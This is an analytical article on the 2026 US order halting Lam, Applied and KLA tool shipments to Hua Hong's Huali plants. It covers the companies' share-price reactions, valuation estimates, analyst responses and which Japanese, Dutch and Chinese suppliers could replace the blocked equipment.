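Losing Huali's order could cost a toolmaker more in a later downturn. While customers are queuing, its factory stays busy because the next customer gets its machine sooner. But the queue is now shorter by Huali's order, so resale only postpones the loss until demand weakens, when the toolmaker will run out of work earlier.

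The companies are also adding capacity, which should shorten the queue even without a downturn. Applied plans to double its late-2026 output of chip systems by 2028, according to Ehsan. If demand has not kept up by then, Applied will have no waiting customer to buy the machines Huali would have taken. This could happen just as Fab 8a is buying most of its equipment.

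## How investors reacted

On 28 April 2026, the day Reuters reported the letters, Lam's shares closed down 3.1%, KLA's 4.7% and Applied's 5.8%, according to The Standard. But chip shares had been falling all morning because of a newspaper report about OpenAI, and the three toolmakers were already down 5% to 6% when the Hua Hong news brought what investingLive called "further modest pressure".

### The OpenAI report came first

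Late on Monday 27 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was worried that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if sales grew too slowly, according to MT Newswires' summary of the report in *Semiconductor Sell-Off Pushes S&P 500, Nasdaq Lower* (2026). OpenAI's contracts help pay for data centres that use AI chips, which chipmakers produce with machines from Lam, Applied and KLA. A cut in OpenAI's spending could therefore eventually reduce the toolmakers' sales.

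Chip shares were also up more than 40% for the year, according to RTHK's *US stocks fall over renewed AI concerns* (2026), a Reuters market report. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies including these three, had risen for 18 sessions in a row until that Monday. The run included every day of the week BIS sent the letters, so the letters had no visible effect on the sector while they were secret.

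The index levels in the table come from updates from the market news service Briefing.com. The Monday figure is from *Semiconductors cool off, major averages modestly lower* (2026). Tuesday's figures are from *Semiconductor weakness weighs on major averages* (2026), *Stocks pressured by rising oil prices, semiconductor weakness* (2026), *Semiconductor sell-off pressures market as oil rises* (2026) and, for the close, *Stocks slip as tech weaknes ahead of FOMC meeting, Mag 7 earnings* (2026).

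| New York time | Event | Chip index, change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:30 a.m. | Neither report is out | −2.0% |
| Late Monday | Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI | |
| Tuesday, 10:05 a.m. | | −3.0% |
| 11:40 a.m. | | −4.6% |
| 12:23 p.m. | Applied and Lam already among the day's worst large companies | |
| About 12:51 p.m. | Reuters story on Hua Hong | |
| 1:10 p.m. | | −4.5% |
| 4:00 p.m. | Market closes | −3.6% |

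The time of the Reuters story has to be inferred. Benzinga's *U.S. Orders Numerous Chip Equipment Companies To Halt Tool Shipments* (2026), which carries the earliest known version, is timestamped 16:51:43 with no time zone. If that is universal time, it was 12:51 p.m. in New York. The timestamp is very unlikely to be New York time, because the market would already have closed, and investingLive described shares reacting to the story during the day.

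A later version of the story, Freifeld's *US orders multiple chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, reported that shares in the three toolmakers were down 4% to 6%, "losing ground after Reuters reported the Commerce Department letters". It also reported that Hua Hong's shares had fallen 3.5% on Tuesday. That fall can't have been a reaction to the story, because the Hong Kong and Shanghai markets had closed more than eight hours before it appeared.

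### The toolmakers against other chip shares

The chip index was down about 4.5% shortly after the Reuters story but regained almost a percentage point by the close. Lam recovered more, gaining back two or three points in the afternoon if it was down 5% to 6% beforehand, and finished slightly ahead of the index. KLA finished 1.1 points behind the index, roughly the same gap as at midday.

Applied is the only one of the three that the news seems like it might have hurt. It finished 2.2 percentage points behind the index and recovered little or nothing while other chip shares were rising. But part of that gap had already opened by midday, and investingLive's figure of "5-6%" is too rough to show how much. The Hua Hong news might account for one or two points of Applied's 5.8% fall.

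Lam fell least of the three on 28 April, which is also odd if investors were mainly worried about lost Chinese sales. investingLive wrote that Lam would probably move most because it had the largest share of sales from China. As a guide, it cited the falls after an earlier set of restrictions, which were about 4.4% for both Applied and Lam and 2.5% for KLA.

Shares in companies that don't sell machines to Hua Hong also fell. CoreWeave, which rents out data centre computing power, fell 5.8%, the same as Applied. Oracle, which relies on OpenAI as a cloud customer, fell 4.1%, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom lost between 1.6% and 4.4%, according to RTHK. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/28/2026* (2026) attributed the market's fall to AI stocks and rising oil prices.

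Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker that was not among the reported recipients, is only a limited comparison for the American toolmakers. Its shares were down more than 2% early on Tuesday in Tokyo, which was still Monday evening in New York (RTTNews, 2026). Tokyo then closed for a holiday on Wednesday. On Thursday morning, Tokyo Electron slipped only 0.2% while the Nikkei index lost 0.8% (RTTNews, *Japanese Market Notably Lower*, 2026). Investors may have thought it would win some of Hua Hong's orders, but American chip shares had also rebounded in the meantime, with the chip index up 2.1% by 11 a.m. on Wednesday (*Memory stocks higher in reaction to earnings*, 2026).

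### What would justify an $11 billion fall

KLA was worth about $226 billion around the time of its April results, according to the market data site Barchart, so a 4.7% fall removes roughly $11 billion of market value. The evidence above suggests that Hua Hong did not cause the whole fall. If it had, the fall would have been reasonable only if investors expected KLA to lose future profits with a present value of roughly $11 billion.

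KLA's shares were trading at nearly 50 times its yearly profit, according to *Earnings call transcript*, an automated summary of its April call. At that ratio, $11 billion of market value corresponds to about $220 million of profit a year. KLA made $1.20 billion of net profit on $3.415 billion of revenue in the March quarter, a margin of 35%. At that margin, it would have to lose about $630 million of sales a year for its yearly profit to fall by $220 million.

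Even that figure is too low unless the lost sales would have kept growing. Investors pay 50 times profit for a company because they expect the profit to rise. If the loss stayed the same each year and investors wanted a 10% return, $11 billion would correspond to $1.1 billion of lost profit and about $3.1 billion of lost sales a year. KLA's sales in all of China were about that much in the nine months to March.

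The capacity-based estimate for the two plants puts KLA's first-year loss at about $100 million in the middle case and $390 million in the high case. Most of this is equipment that Huali would buy once. In the high case, KLA would lose about $750 million of machine sales over three years, including about $260 million of profit. It would also lose about $38 million a year of parts and service income, which could be worth another $660 million to shareholders if it never came back. The lost profit and service income would total about $0.9 billion, or 0.4% of KLA's market value, while the shares fell by more than ten times that percentage.

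KLA trailed the index by 1.1 points, which is easier to reconcile with the order. That gap equals about $2.5 billion, which by the same method corresponds to a lasting loss of roughly $140 million in annual sales. But according to Barchart, KLA's shares had moved by more than 5% on 19 occasions in the previous year, so a one-point gap on a single day could easily be chance.

Investors could also have sold because they expected more restrictions. The MATCH Act had just passed a House committee, and BIS had turned its 2022 letters into general rules. A small increase in the chance of losing a much larger part of the Chinese market could reduce the companies' value by more than the loss of all sales to Fab 6 and Fab 8a. A fall in share prices is therefore a poor measure of the loss from these two plants, even on a day with no other news.

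### KLA's April results and later reports

The prices below allow for KLA's 10-for-1 share split in June.

KLA closed at $181.62 on Wednesday 29 April, the day after the Reuters story. This was above the $179.60 that Barchart had listed in mid-April as the stock's high for the year.

KLA then published its results. Its shares fell even though revenue and profit both beat analysts' expectations. The shares opened 7% lower on Thursday, at $168.80, according to MarketBeat. They later rose to $174.40, still down 4%.

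The order could have played some part, since management had answered a question about the letter on the same call, but the published explanations are about other things. AllInvestView's *KLA Corporation Earnings Recaps* (2026) cites higher operating expenses, and the automated summary of the call mentions the high share price, tariffs and supply problems. KLA's revenue forecast also only roughly matched what analysts had expected, which may have disappointed people who had bought after a long rise. Management's answer about the letter should have reassured anyone worried about it.

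By late July, KLA's shares were up more than 57% for the year, Babu reported for Reuters. They had been up 36% in mid-April, at $173.30, so the July price must have been around $200, about 10% higher than just before the April results. The shares fell 9% in late trading on 28 July, after KLA again beat expectations. FN2's *KLA Corporation earnings overview* gives the full drop as 10.8%, which would have taken the shares to about $178, slightly below their price on 29 April.

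That drop came in a bad week for chip shares. On 27 July, American chip shares fell on a report that a Chinese company had begun making its own immersion lithography machines, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). Financial News (2026) reported that Tokyo Electron and the chip-testing company Advantest each lost more than 10% in a day in Tokyo, amid worries about competition from a Chinese memory maker. Investors' worries about China that week were about Chinese competitors rather than the halt, and KLA's results came three months after the letters.

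In October 2026, Lam's shares also fell after it reported September-quarter results, according to 24/7 Wall St., even though it had beaten estimates and its China revenue had reached a five-quarter high. Expectations were so high that a fall after good results is weak evidence of lost Chinese sales at either company.

### What analysts wrote

No analyst appears to have publicly cut a rating or a profit estimate because of the order. Baselight's *Lam Research gains 23 FY EPS upgrades but stock declines* (2026) counted 23 increases and no cuts in analysts' forecasts of Lam's yearly earnings per share in the seven days to 29 April. The average forecast rose 6.4% to $5.68.

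This evidence is weaker than it looks because the seven days began around the time of Lam's results on 22 April. Analysts were probably responding to those results, and they had only had a day to respond to the Reuters report. Baselight's share prices are also unreliable. It lists Lam as closing down 0.5% on 28 April, while Reuters reported a 3.1% fall, and it lists AMD as gaining 3.6% on a day when Reuters reported that the stock was falling.

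A Bank of America note praised Lam for gaining market share in etching and deposition, according to Seeking Alpha's *Lam Research saw 'impressive' share gains in Q1, BofA says*. The summary adds that the order could restrict future deliveries to Hua Hong, but it is unclear whether the bank gave that warning. The summary also appears to describe Hua Hong, incorrectly, as a region of China.

Analysts became more optimistic about KLA after its April results. Needham raised its price target to the equivalent of $200 and kept its "buy" rating, according to Rallies' *KLA jumps as Q3 beat and June-quarter outlook drive renewed bullish calls*. Morgan Stanley also raised its target, apparently because it expected stronger growth in 2027. Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley resets KLA Corp stock forecast* names China as one of KLA's biggest near-term risks, based on KLA's total sales there.

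The order does not seem to have dominated the earnings calls either. One analyst asked KLA about the letter in April, but the five questions Barchart picked as the best from that call were instead about waiting times, long-term growth, the sources of new demand, memory prices and advanced packaging. In July, one analyst asked KLA whether restrictions were holding back its growth, and another asked Lam about demand in China generally.

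AlphaStreet's *Applied Materials Faces a Fresh China Overhang* (2026), a commentary published the day the story broke, called the order "more of an overhang than a clean earnings event". It argued that investors would value Applied's growth less highly if they couldn't tell which customers the company would be allowed to keep. It suggested watching whether management began to describe China as a larger drag on shipments. Applied instead became more optimistic about China over the following months.

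### The fall in mid-April

KLA had already fallen 4.2% and Lam 3.8% in a single session in mid-April, before the week BIS sent the letters. Barchart attributed the declines mainly to a disclosure by "a major U.S. wafer-fab equipment company" that it expected to lose revenue in fiscal 2026 because of a BIS export-control update. Barchart also cited ASML's weak second-quarter forecast and said some investors may have been taking profits after several days of gains.

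Barchart did not name the company or give an amount, but its description closely matches Applied's October 2025 forecast of the Affiliates Rule's effect, which included services and covered the 2026 financial year. Lam's forecast was for the calendar year. According to TrendForce, analysts told Reuters that the rule could drastically increase the number of companies needing licences.

By April 2026 Applied's forecast was out of date, because BIS had suspended the rule and Applied had put the sales back into its plans. If a new loss had been large enough to announce between quarterly reports, management would probably have mentioned it again on Applied's May call, but its prepared remarks included no such figure. Barchart, which publishes many such short articles from a template, most likely attributed a new fall in the shares to an old announcement, though Applied may have made a separate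 disclosure in April.

If the announcement was old, ASML's forecast and profit-taking better explain the fall. If it was new, it still concerned an export-control update that a company had already disclosed, and BIS had not yet sent the Hua Hong letters. Either way, the mid-April losses don't belong in any estimate of what the order cost shareholders.

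## Who could supply Hua Hong instead

Hua Hong may be able to replace the blocked machines with foreign or Chinese ones, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard in April. Lam, Applied and KLA could then lose later orders as well as the first ones. Engineers tune a chipmaking process to particular machines and have to retest it if they change one, so a plant that starts with a rival's tools tends to keep buying them.

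To replace the three companies' tools, Hua Hong can buy from Japan and the Netherlands as well as from Chinese suppliers. Japanese and Dutch export rules are looser than American ones. McGuire (2025) explained in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that both governments restrict much the same advanced tools across China as Washington does, but don't stop ordinary tools from going to advanced Chinese plants. Japanese and Dutch companies can therefore supply most of the tools for a 28 nm line and the less specialised ones for a 7 nm line.

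### Etching and deposition

Etching tools are probably the American machines that Hua Hong could replace most easily. American companies, chiefly Lam and Applied, had 59% of world sales of dry etching tools in 2024, against 29% for Japanese companies and 11% for Chinese ones, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The obvious Japanese replacement is Tokyo Electron. The two main Chinese suppliers, Naura and AMEC, each had about 5% of world sales.

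Chinese companies do much better at home. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) cites industry association figures that put their share in China above 40% for both etching and thin-film deposition in 2025. TrendForce reported in February that Naura is already mass-producing 28 nm etching tools. AMEC is the stronger candidate for 7 nm because its 5 nm etching tools have entered validation at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (van Gerven, 2026). Even if those tools pass for some steps, that wouldn't show that AMEC could replace every Lam machine, because a 7 nm chip needs many different kinds of etch.

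Deposition is harder to generalise about because plants use several methods. In physical vapour deposition, used mostly for metal films, American companies have 86% of world sales and Naura has about 10%, according to CSET. Japanese and Dutch suppliers have almost none, so any business Applied loses there will probably go to a Chinese company. In chemical vapour deposition, which forms films from reacting gases, American companies have 78% of sales and Chinese companies, mainly Piotech and Naura, have 7%.

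Chinese suppliers are weakest in atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. They have less than 1% of world sales. The method matters more at 7 nm than at 28 nm, partly because plants that print a layer in several passes use these very even films to position the finest lines. Hua Hong's most likely alternatives are ASM International of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron, but the Dutch and Japanese governments are most likely to restrict the companies' most advanced machines.

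Applied also sells polishing machines, which flatten the wafer between steps. Its Chinese competitor, Hwatsing, raised China's share of that market from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. According to CSET, Hwatsing's annual report for 2024 lists Hua Hong among the chipmakers adopting its machines.

### Process control

KLA would be the hardest of the three to replace. Chinese suppliers held 25% of the Chinese market for measurement tools in 2025, according to van Gerven. Chinese companies such as Skyverse also sell inspection tools, mostly for mature nodes. Hitachi High-Tech of Japan makes electron microscopes that measure circuit lines, and ASML sells some measurement and inspection systems. None of these companies matches KLA's range, especially in optical machines that search patterned wafers for tiny defects.

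McGuire told Congress that the five largest toolmakers, including KLA, held 100% of the market for measurement and inspection tools. That is hard to reconcile with Chinese toolmakers having 25% of the market in China, though it may be nearly true for the most advanced tools.

A 7 nm line can run with poorer inspection, but its operator will find defects later and scrap more wafers. Hua Hong would therefore have a strong reason to return to KLA if BIS ever allowed it.

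| Tool type | Main American sellers | Japanese and Dutch alternatives | Chinese alternatives | American share of world sales, 2024 (CSET) | Chinese share in China, 2025 (van Gerven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam, Applied | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi High-Tech | AMEC, Naura | 59% (dry etching) | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Applied, Lam | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai, ASM International | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | 61% | Over 40% |
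| Process control | KLA, Applied | Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | Skyverse | | 25% |

Global market shares measure sales, so they don't show whose machines would work at Fab 6. CSET itself warns against using them to judge what a company's tools can do.

### SiCarrier at Fab 6

SiCarrier was helping Huali with its 7 nm research at Fab 6 before the order. It tested its equipment at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a copy of Reuters's March story.

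Only a single source described SiCarrier's role, and Reuters could not determine which major suppliers had taken part. It is therefore unclear whether SiCarrier's machines do critical steps on the 7 nm line or are there mainly for trials. Huali had nonetheless started working with a replacement supplier months before the halt.

### How far the order should reach

McGuire demands that the order cover toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries because of a gap in earlier controls. His testimony describes how foreign subsidiaries of American companies could sell certain tools to some plants on the Entity List when the parent company could not. In 2024 BIS extended its rules to many foreign-made tools with American content or technology, partly to close this gap. But Hua Hong was not on the Entity List when BIS sent the letters, so foreign subsidiaries may still have been able to sell it tools that their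 parent companies could not, unless the letters covered those sales too.

If the letters left out American toolmakers' factories in Southeast Asia, Hua Hong would hardly need a substitute, and Lam, Applied and KLA would keep much of the business. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* reports that Applied says it does half of its manufacturing in Singapore. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* reports that Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei Asia that American toolmakers' expansion in Southeast Asia was the main reason China was importing more tools from there.

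McGuire had said in November 2025 that Huali was developing a 7 nm process and belonged on the Entity List. He also wanted BIS to block all shipments to China of tools that can process 300 mm wafers, the size modern plants use. That would cost the three companies far more than an order covering two plants.

Jack Burnham argued in a piece for FDD that Washington cannot fully stop China from expanding its foundries while ASML services machines there and Tokyo Electron sells to Chinese companies. He wants the United States to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their controls, and to raise the possibility of applying American rules to their tools if they don't.

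The MATCH Act would turn that threat into law. It would give the two countries 150 days to align their controls before Washington acted alone, according to The Next Web. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures on China to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of bills to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes them as restrictions on sales of advanced chips and does not name the MATCH Act, so his support may not extend to limits on chipmaking tools.

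### The case against one-sided controls

The toolmakers complain that controls applying only to them shift sales to their competitors. Lam's October report and Higgins's remarks on KLA's July call both point to such competition.

CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral controls also do harm in the longer term, because they have made Chinese chipmakers doubt that American suppliers are reliable and "turbocharged" efforts to replace American tools in their plants. The resulting sales give Chinese toolmakers money for research, and their customers help them improve the machines.

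Supporters of stricter controls accept much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation warns in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* that uneven controls could leave China with the tools while allied competitors undercut American companies. The two sides disagree mainly about the remedy, which the foundation says is for the allies to match the American restrictions.

McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from Chinese customers that American companies couldn't sell to more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. This is good evidence that foreign companies sell where American companies can't, but the increase overstates what the American companies lost. ASML mostly sells lithography machines, which Lam, Applied and KLA do not make. Tokyo Electron is the more direct rival,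 but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from Tokyo Electron.

There is no public sign that Tokyo Electron has taken over an order from Fab 6 or Fab 8a. The company already got more than 40% of its fiscal 2025 revenue from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. In December 2025 its finance chief expected that share to fall to around 35%. Equipment has been scarce in 2026, so Hua Hong may have had to wait for Japanese machines even where the Japanese government allowed the sale.

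### Chinese toolmakers were already growing

Naura rose from eighth place among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, behind ASML, Applied, Lam and Tokyo Electron, according to TrendForce. Piotech's revenue grew 57% in the first quarter of 2026, before the letters, according to Quartr's *Piotech (688072) H2 2025 earnings summary*.

Estimates of the Chinese suppliers' total share of their home market differ. The industry association put it at 35% in 2025, up ten percentage points from 2024. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030. The association's figure may be too high, but both sources show that Chinese companies were gaining share quickly before April.

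AMEC's expansion in Shanghai, announced in August, was probably not a response to the order. The company will spend $520 million to make etching, deposition and inspection equipment there, and expects the plant to bring in about $446 million a year once it is fully running, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026). But the first phase of the site opened in 2024, and AMEC already had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). AMEC was already growing fast enough to justify a new factory without demand from the two Hua Hong plants.

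Hua Hong's orders would add only modestly to Chinese suppliers' combined sales. Reuters reported on 5 August that Deutsche Bank expected these suppliers to take 25% to 30% of a $28 billion Chinese market in 2026, or $7 billion to $8.4 billion. In the middle case for the two plants, the three American companies would lose about $450 million of machine sales in the first year. If Chinese companies won all of those orders and charged 20% to 30% less, their sales would rise by roughly 4% to 5%.

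Even that may be too high, because Bernstein's forecast for the whole Chinese market was $58 billion. The two banks must be counting different things. On Bernstein's figures, Chinese suppliers would sell about $15 billion and gain closer to 2%.

### Samsung and SK Hynix's tests

The best 2026 evidence for the industry's argument about trust comes from South Korean companies. Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Samsung and SK Hynix had been evaluating AMEC's etching tools for their memory plants in China but had not decided on wider use. Both companies denied testing AMEC equipment for use there.

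The sources said the two chipmakers wanted a reserve supplier in case Washington stopped American companies from servicing, repairing or replacing tools already in the plants. Applied and Lam supply many of the etching machines there, so they would lose business if the reserve supplier became the main one. CSIS describes this mechanism, which affects customers that the Hua Hong letters don't.

But the tests began about two years before the August report, so the April order cannot have prompted them. The sources attributed the tests to uncertainty over whether the plants could keep importing American tools. In 2025 Washington revoked a standing permission for such imports and replaced it with a licence covering only 2026. The Hua Hong letters may have added to the uncertainty, particularly if they also cover maintenance.

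Price could also help AMEC. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones. He was speaking of Chinese tools generally, not the machines in these tests, and the savings on a cheaper etcher could be lost if it ruins more wafers.

### The lithography report

On 27 July The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion lithography machines, the type that Chinese plants use for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The next day Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Aishengna. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers.

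Lithography is the main obstacle to building a plant without foreign tools, so these machines matter even though they don't replace anything that Lam, Applied or KLA sells. McGuire estimated in 2025 that China could reach only 90 nm with its own equipment. A working immersion machine would remove much of that obstacle and would protect Hua Hong if the MATCH Act cut off supplies from ASML. Aishengna is also connected to SiCarrier, the supplier already at Fab 6, because it took in a team from SiCarrier's affiliate Yuliangsheng.

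Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Five machines is also a small number compared with the 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024, by McGuire's count. JPMorgan's analysts noted that making a few machines is different from running them reliably in mass production. Engineers cited by China Daily expect Chinese chipmakers to need years to fit domestic tools into working production lines without losing too many good chips.

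### KLA's answer on Chinese competition

On KLA's call the same day, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked what made process control harder for Chinese companies to copy. Rick Wallace said the process control market has many different products that each sell in small numbers, while lithography involves larger numbers of similar machines. KLA also has 1,600 to 1,700 applications engineers who work with customers, and it uses what it learns at the most advanced plants to improve the rest of its range.

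This fits the low Chinese share in process control, though a chief executive would naturally stress his company's strengths. Wallace said KLA does well when there is fair competition and "we're allowed to compete", but it may not be allowed to compete at Fab 6. A Chinese competitor whose engineers solve defects there will gain some of the same experience that Wallace considers KLA's advantage.

### What the April order changed

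Beijing was already pushing chipmakers away from American machines. Two months before the letters, TrendForce wrote that chipmakers reportedly had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, and that the government wanted domestic tools to make up 70% of those used in mature processes by 2027. If Fab 8a had to follow the 50% rule, Lam, Applied and KLA would have been competing with Japanese and European companies for at most half of its equipment orders.

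Without the order, Huali could have bought Chinese etchers where they were good enough and kept buying KLA's inspection tools and Applied's metal deposition machines, for which the Chinese substitutes are weaker. Now its engineers have to make those substitutes work, and the Chinese suppliers get a 7 nm line on which to improve them.

The loss is most likely to last at Fab 8a, where Huali is choosing its first machines. The American tools on Fab 6's 28 nm lines will need parts and service for years, and Huali would probably buy both again if BIS allowed it. The three companies can apparently still supply Hua Hong's Wuxi projects, but managers there have seen how quickly the US government can cut off a plant.
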